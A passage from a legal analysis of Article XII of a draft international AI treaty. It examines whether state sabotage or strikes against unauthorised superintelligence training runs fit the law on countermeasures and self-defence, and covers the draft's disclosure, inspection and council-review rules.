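| Reversibility | As far as possible | Not mentioned |
| Proportionality | To the injury suffered | To what prevention requires |
| Termination | When the other state has complied | On certification, loss of the chips, or the acting state's own decision |
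| Review | Only if a court or tribunal has jurisdiction | By the council, after the action |

Replacing inducement with prevention changes several other conditions. A target can still end an action by meeting the published conditions, so it may have some reason to comply, but the action does not have to give it that chance. Sabotage that makes the run impossible would satisfy Article XII, whereas lawyers disagree about whether existing law allows a state to end a breach by direct action.

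Proportionality also becomes a much looser limit once the council weighs the response against the feared catastrophe, which the drafters compare to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The requirement of necessity would then have to be the main limit on the response. It might also partly replace the missing duty of reversibility, by ruling out destruction where a temporary measure would be enough.

The notes on withdrawal in the revised version describe a more reversible tool. Manufacturers could build locks into new AI chips so that the chips worked only while several parties kept renewing their licences. If one country left the treaty, the others could refuse to renew the licences for its chips, and could restore them later. Scher and colleagues left this out of the treaty because they wanted to keep its deterrents to a minimum.

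Oddly, Article XII does not require a state to make a demand before acting. The treaty has a procedure for complaints between parties, under which the accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. But Article XII does not require a state to use this procedure first, and the procedure does not cover states outside the treaty.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats warn its government that conventional weapons would be used to destroy the site unless it was shut down. That message would contain both a demand and a notice. Adding one sentence to Article XII could make such a message compulsory.

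### Disclosure after the act

The public statement is the draft's most useful addition. Existing law does not clearly require a state to admit a countermeasure it took without notice. The treaty would. The state's promise to stop on stated conditions would also mean little unless it identified itself. Engineers whose model had been corrupted would learn that sabotage had damaged it, and roughly where to look. The state would not have to reveal how it got in, which addresses much of the British and Norwegian concern about exposing secret methods.

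Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent for Protective Actions, but Stuxnet would have broken this rule because no government has issued a statement about it.

The phrase "as soon as security permits" is the weak point, because the saboteur decides when security permits a statement. A state that hoped to use the same malware again might decide that it never does. Until the state made a statement, the target could not meet the conditions, because it would not have seen them.

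The draft treaty sets firm deadlines elsewhere. For example, in an emergency the head of the technical agency can tighten the limits on training, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A similar deadline for the public statement would close most of the gap.

### States inside and outside the treaty

Under Article 55, the ILC's articles do not apply where more specific rules of international law govern the matter. States can therefore agree on different conditions for responding to a breach. According to the ILC's commentary, there must be an actual inconsistency between the two sets of rules, or a sign that one was meant to exclude the other. A party whose model had been deleted might argue that the reversibility rule in Article 49(3) still applied, since the treaty does not mention reversibility.

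A state that carried out sabotage within the treaty's terms would have a good argument that it broke no obligation, because the target had accepted those terms by joining. The sabotage would then not need to be justified as a countermeasure.

That answer works less well for an air strike. Duties under the UN Charter, including the ban on force, prevail over duties under other treaties. A government can invite foreign forces onto its territory, but it is doubtful whether signing a treaty years earlier counts as an invitation to bomb a data centre that the government is now trying to defend.

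A treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, so the draft's limits would not bind states that never joined, even though Article XII refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" them. Sabotage against such a state would fail the first condition for a countermeasure unless the state had broken some other obligation. The target might then be entitled to take countermeasures of its own, since only parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country. The problem would then remain only for the holdouts, but they are the states most likely to become targets.

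A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. The legal basis is stronger here, because the state accepted this clause when it joined, and a treaty can provide that some duties survive withdrawal.

For everyone else, the draft relies on self-defence. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter (not the ILC's Article 51, on proportionality) and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. The Charter recognises the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. Acting against a danger that is still developing is much more controversial, and training a model is not in itself an attack. The parties can record their own view of self-defence in a treaty, but they cannot change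 the Charter for states that disagree.

Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition. The comparison is awkward, because an alliance like NATO promises to respond after someone attacks a member. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an online copy of Yudkowsky's 2023 article for TIME, knew of no treaty that permits force against an outsider unless a member has been attacked. The commenter rejected Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent because it was unlawful. The comment is anonymous and not a legal opinion, but the Security Council did unanimously condemn the strike.

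The revised draft's precedents have a similar weakness. Apart from Stuxnet, they include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states sometimes attack dangerous programmes, but not that a treaty let each state decide when to do so. The draft also cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which authorises force but leaves the decision to the Security Council.

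### Whether a state can wait for a review

The drafters argue that states should be allowed to act alone mainly because delay could be fatal. They want to prevent even one superintelligence, anywhere, because they do not expect anyone to survive the first mistake. Their treaty lets countries keep monitored chips, so a government that decided to cheat might need little time. If AI systems had begun to automate AI research by then, it could need even less, and a council that debated for weeks might decide too late.

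Scher and colleagues also think frightened governments would attack such a project whatever a treaty said. They prefer to say so openly, which similar agreements usually don't, partly because a clear threat deters better and partly because they can then attach limits to it.

This is a good argument for having rules about sabotage, but a weaker one for letting each state assess the evidence alone. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had, and a later review could not have undone the invasion. A government looking for signs of a secret AI project would face a similar risk of error and might be just as confident.

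An inspection could often resolve a state's suspicion before it attacks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires a party to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the agency's call, once a majority of the council has approved the visit. A suspicious state could usually wait for an inspection unless the run was almost finished, but Article XII doesn't require it to ask for one before attacking.

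The revised version makes the problem worse. An inspection now needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own data centre. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence, and would have a better excuse for acting on it. The same rule would protect the saboteur afterwards, because the council could not find an American operation unnecessary unless the United States agreed. Either country can also veto the technical agency's decisions, which might let a saboteur block the certificate that would end its own operation.

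The original council of fifteen would be slower, but no single member could block a finding against itself. The drafters could also set different rules for pausing a run and for destroying it. They might let a party lock a rival out for a few days on its own judgement while inspectors visited the site, but require a majority vote for anything irreversible.
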